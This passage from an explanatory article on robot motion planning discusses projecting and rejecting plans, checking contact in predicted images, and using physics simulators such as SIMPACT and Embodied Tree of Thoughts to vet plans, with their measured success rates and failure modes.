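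*DDAT* (2025) explains why diffusion planners need such corrections. These planners generate all the states of a plan at once, which avoids accumulated error, but nothing guarantees that the robot can get from one state to the next. The missing guarantee matters most for robots with fewer motors than ways to move. Many systems generate a new plan every few steps. Others project the finished trajectory, or project during generation so that the network can adapt to the correction.

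Projection can also stop a plan short of its goal. *Trajectory Planning without Trajectory Data* (2026) moves a state towards the goal and then projects the movement back onto directions that the data support. Each projection shortens the step, so the path can remain feasible and still miss the goal. The paper adds a correction term to recover the lost distance. Unlike the progress lost in a false lift, the progress lost in a reach around an obstacle might have been real.

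The corrected motion may also look unlike anything in the recordings. *Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints* (2025) reports that its own method, which only steers generation towards permitted trajectories, achieved higher success and fewer violations overall than planners that project. The method does not guarantee that any given trajectory will be permitted.

### Rejecting finished plans

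A planner can also finish its search first and check the results afterwards:

1. Sort the finished plans by predicted cost.
2. Compute the violation of the cheapest plan. If it exceeds the tolerance, discard the plan and check the next one.
3. Execute the first plan that passes. If none passes, search again or keep the robot still.

A checker can sometimes save part of a plan that breaks a rule. *AntiGrounding* (2025) keeps the part before the first violation if the robot can use it. Any later change to the plan calls for another check. *PhysLoop* (2026), a system for generating videos, repeats its checks on the final video because refinement can alter motion that passed earlier. A few gradient steps could also alter motion in a robot plan that was already approved.

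Suppose the planner returns these three plans for the carton:

| Plan | Predicted height (cm) | Smallest predicted gap (cm) | Violation (cm) | Check | Real height (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False lift | 15 | 3 | 15 | Fails | 0 |
| Grazing contact | 15 | 0 | 0 | Passes | 0 |
| Firm grasp | 11 | 0 | 0 | Passes | 11 |

The planner discards the false lift and executes the grazing plan. In reality, the edge of one finger brushes the carton with a force of perhaps 0.5 newtons. With a friction coefficient of 0.6, that can support only 0.3 newtons of the carton's 4.9-newton weight. But the model predicts that both fingers will press firmly against the carton, with no gap, no overlapping bodies, and a strong enough grip. Every check passes because the predicted motion is physically possible, even though these commands don't produce it.

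A checker that misses a few false lifts only makes them rarer, as a penalty during training does, and a long search can still find one. If the misses share a feature, such as a particular camera angle, a search that uses the checker's output can concentrate on them. This risk is greater when the planner uses the checker as a penalty than when it checks only a few finished plans, because the penalty influences every round of the search.

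### Measuring contact in images

The contact test needs heights and gaps, which a model that works on image features doesn't predict. An engineer has to train a decoder to estimate them from the features, and the decoder can be wrong too. For example, it may have been trained on features of real images, while the planner can reach features that no real image produces. If the penalty uses the decoded gap, the planner can then reduce the penalty by finding features that decode to "the gripper touches the carton", whether or not the gripper would actually touch it.

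To check physical rules in predicted video, a program must first find the objects in the frames. *RoboProbe* combines image segmentation, point tracking and 3D reconstruction with a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, for its checks. In 52 videos, the system had to repair the outlines of objects or robots before it could judge contact properly. The repair raised the chance that it scored a video with a contact violation higher than one without, from 79% to 92%.

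Even so, Yang, Ni and colleagues found that the contact check raised false alarms on 17.7% of real recordings, more than any of their other checks. If used to filter plans, it might therefore discard about one good plan in six. Each call to the commercial model behind these checks costs 4 to 7 cents. At one call per plan, a search over 9,000 plans would cost at least $360, so such a check makes sense only for a few finished plans.

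The tolerance determines which errors the checker makes. *PhysLoop* counts two objects as touching if the simulator reports a contact or the boxes around them come within 4 cm. With that tolerance, a gripper 3 cm from the carton counts as touching it, so the false lift passes. With a tolerance of 5 mm and a measurement error of 1 cm, a firm grasp can look like a miss, and the checker then rejects a real lift. A tolerance between 1 and 2 cm would separate the real lift from the false one at that measurement error, but no tolerance could reliably separate a firm grasp from a 5 mm miss.

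### Simulators as judges

A physics simulator can catch the grazing plan because it computes the motion from the robot's commands, not from the learned model's prediction. If the simulated finger only brushes the carton, the carton stays on the table. This requires a simulated copy of the real scene, which several recent systems build from a single camera image with depth.

*SIMPACT* (Liu, Yao et al., 2025) uses a vision-language model to propose ten action sequences and runs each in such a simulator. The model then receives images and positions from these trials and proposes an improved sequence. If the model rates the simulated result as successful, the robot executes the sequence. Otherwise the system tries again, up to three times. The seven real-world tasks included pushing a carton without toppling it, stacking bowls and bending a rope into a U.

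Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Tree of Thoughts*, plan with larger actions such as "pick up the ball" and "close the drawer". A vision-language model first proposes several complete plans, and the system merges them into a tree in which plans with the same opening actions share a branch. The search then works through the tree one level at a time:

1. Run the next action in the simulator, starting from the state its predecessor left.
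2. Show the vision-language model the simulated images and ask whether the action worked and left the other objects undisturbed.
3. If it did, add the following actions to the queue. If it was the last action of a plan, return that plan.
4. If it did not, remove the branch, ask the model why the action failed, and add a revised plan to the tree.

In one task, a tennis ball lies in the path of a microwave door. The simulated door knocks the ball off the desk, so the revised plan moves the ball first. Checking a plan in simulation first helps most when a mistake can't be undone. A competing method that reacted only after real failures, using recovery plans written by people, succeeded in 66.3% of trials, but those plans didn't help when the robot couldn't reverse the damage.

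Both groups ran ten trials per task on a real arm and tested versions of their methods with parts removed. The averages for *SIMPACT* are calculated from its results on each task.

| Version | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| *SIMPACT*, complete | 71 |
| *SIMPACT*, choosing among the first ten proposals only | 46 |
| *SIMPACT*, without simulation | 14 |
| *Embodied Tree of Thoughts*, complete | 88.8 |
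| *Embodied Tree of Thoughts*, without revised plans | 35.0 |
| *Embodied Tree of Thoughts*, video model in place of the simulator | 21.3 |

The simulator made a large difference in both systems, but rejecting bad plans accounts for only part of it. Without plan revision, *Embodied Tree of Thoughts* failed every trial of five tasks because all its initial plans were bad. Rejection also can't make up for poor proposals. When Liu, Yao and colleagues replaced the model's proposals with five times as many random ones, average success fell to 4%.

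The comparison with a video model bears most directly on exploited predictions. Xu and colleagues kept the planner and tasks the same but replaced the simulator with a model that generated a video of each action from a real starting image. In one task, an apple sits on top of a pen holder. The simulator correctly predicted that the pen would slip off the apple, whereas the video showed the pen going into the holder. Nothing in that prediction would lead the planner to move the apple. However, the video model received written instructions, while the simulator received the robot's movements and the measured shapes of the objects, so the two predictors differed in the information they received as well as in their physics.

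### What the simulator gets wrong

Xu and colleagues' complete system failed in 9 of 80 trials. They attribute four of the failures to execution, four to depth measurement and one to a wrong prediction by the simulator.

In the failure blamed on the simulator, putting a pen into a holder should have tipped the holder over. In the simulation, the pen came to rest against the gripper instead, so the planner accepted a plan that couldn't work. The grazing plan was the same kind of failure.

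The simulator may have contributed to between one and five of the nine failures, depending on how many of the execution failures are attributed to it. These included an apple that got wedged in a holder when the gripper pressed down, and Xu and colleagues attribute such failures mainly to control errors and contact effects that the simulator doesn't model. With so few cases, any estimate of the simulator's share is imprecise.

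A simulated copy can be wrong about an object's shape or material. A single camera doesn't see the back of the carton. If the reconstruction makes the carton 1 cm too wide, a finger that would only graze the real carton grips the simulated one. *SIMPACT* uses a vision-language model to estimate masses and friction coefficients. If the friction estimate is too high, the real carton can slip from a grip that works in simulation.

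*Robot Learning from a Physical World Model* (2025) combines generated video with a reconstructed physical scene. Its method succeeded in 82% of trials across ten real tasks, with ten trials per task, compared with 67% for the next best method, which has no such scene. Grasping failures fell from 18% to 3% and tracking failures from 5% to zero. If these are percentages of all trials, other failures rose from 10% to 15%. The paper notes that the reconstruction may be inaccurate in areas the camera couldn't see.

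There is little controlled evidence on physical checks during planning. A direct test would run the same learned dynamics model and search with and without a single physical rule, using the same amount of computation, and compare predicted with executed results. None of these experiments does that. In *SIMPACT*, the version without simulation relies on a vision-language model's own judgement, and *Robot Learning from a Physical World Model* compares whole systems. Most of the evidence also comes from searches over a few dozen plans at most, which give the planner little chance to find the simulator's errors. The same simulators might be less reliable when used to evaluate thousands of optimised plans.

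A learned model can also be used to check a simulator. In *One Prior, Two Dynamics* (2026), a language model rebuilt a scene in MuJoCo from a humanoid robot's camera image, and a learned video model predicted the result of the same motion from the original photograph. In one case, the robot lifted a salt shaker in the simulation, but the shaker stayed on the table in the video model's prediction. Nobody executed the motion, so it isn't known which prediction was right, but the disagreement is a reason to examine the plan before the robot moves.

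The two predictors can make the same error, as the networks in an ensemble can, because both start from the same photograph. If the gap between the finger and the salt shaker isn't visible in the photograph, both can wrongly predict that the shaker will be lifted.
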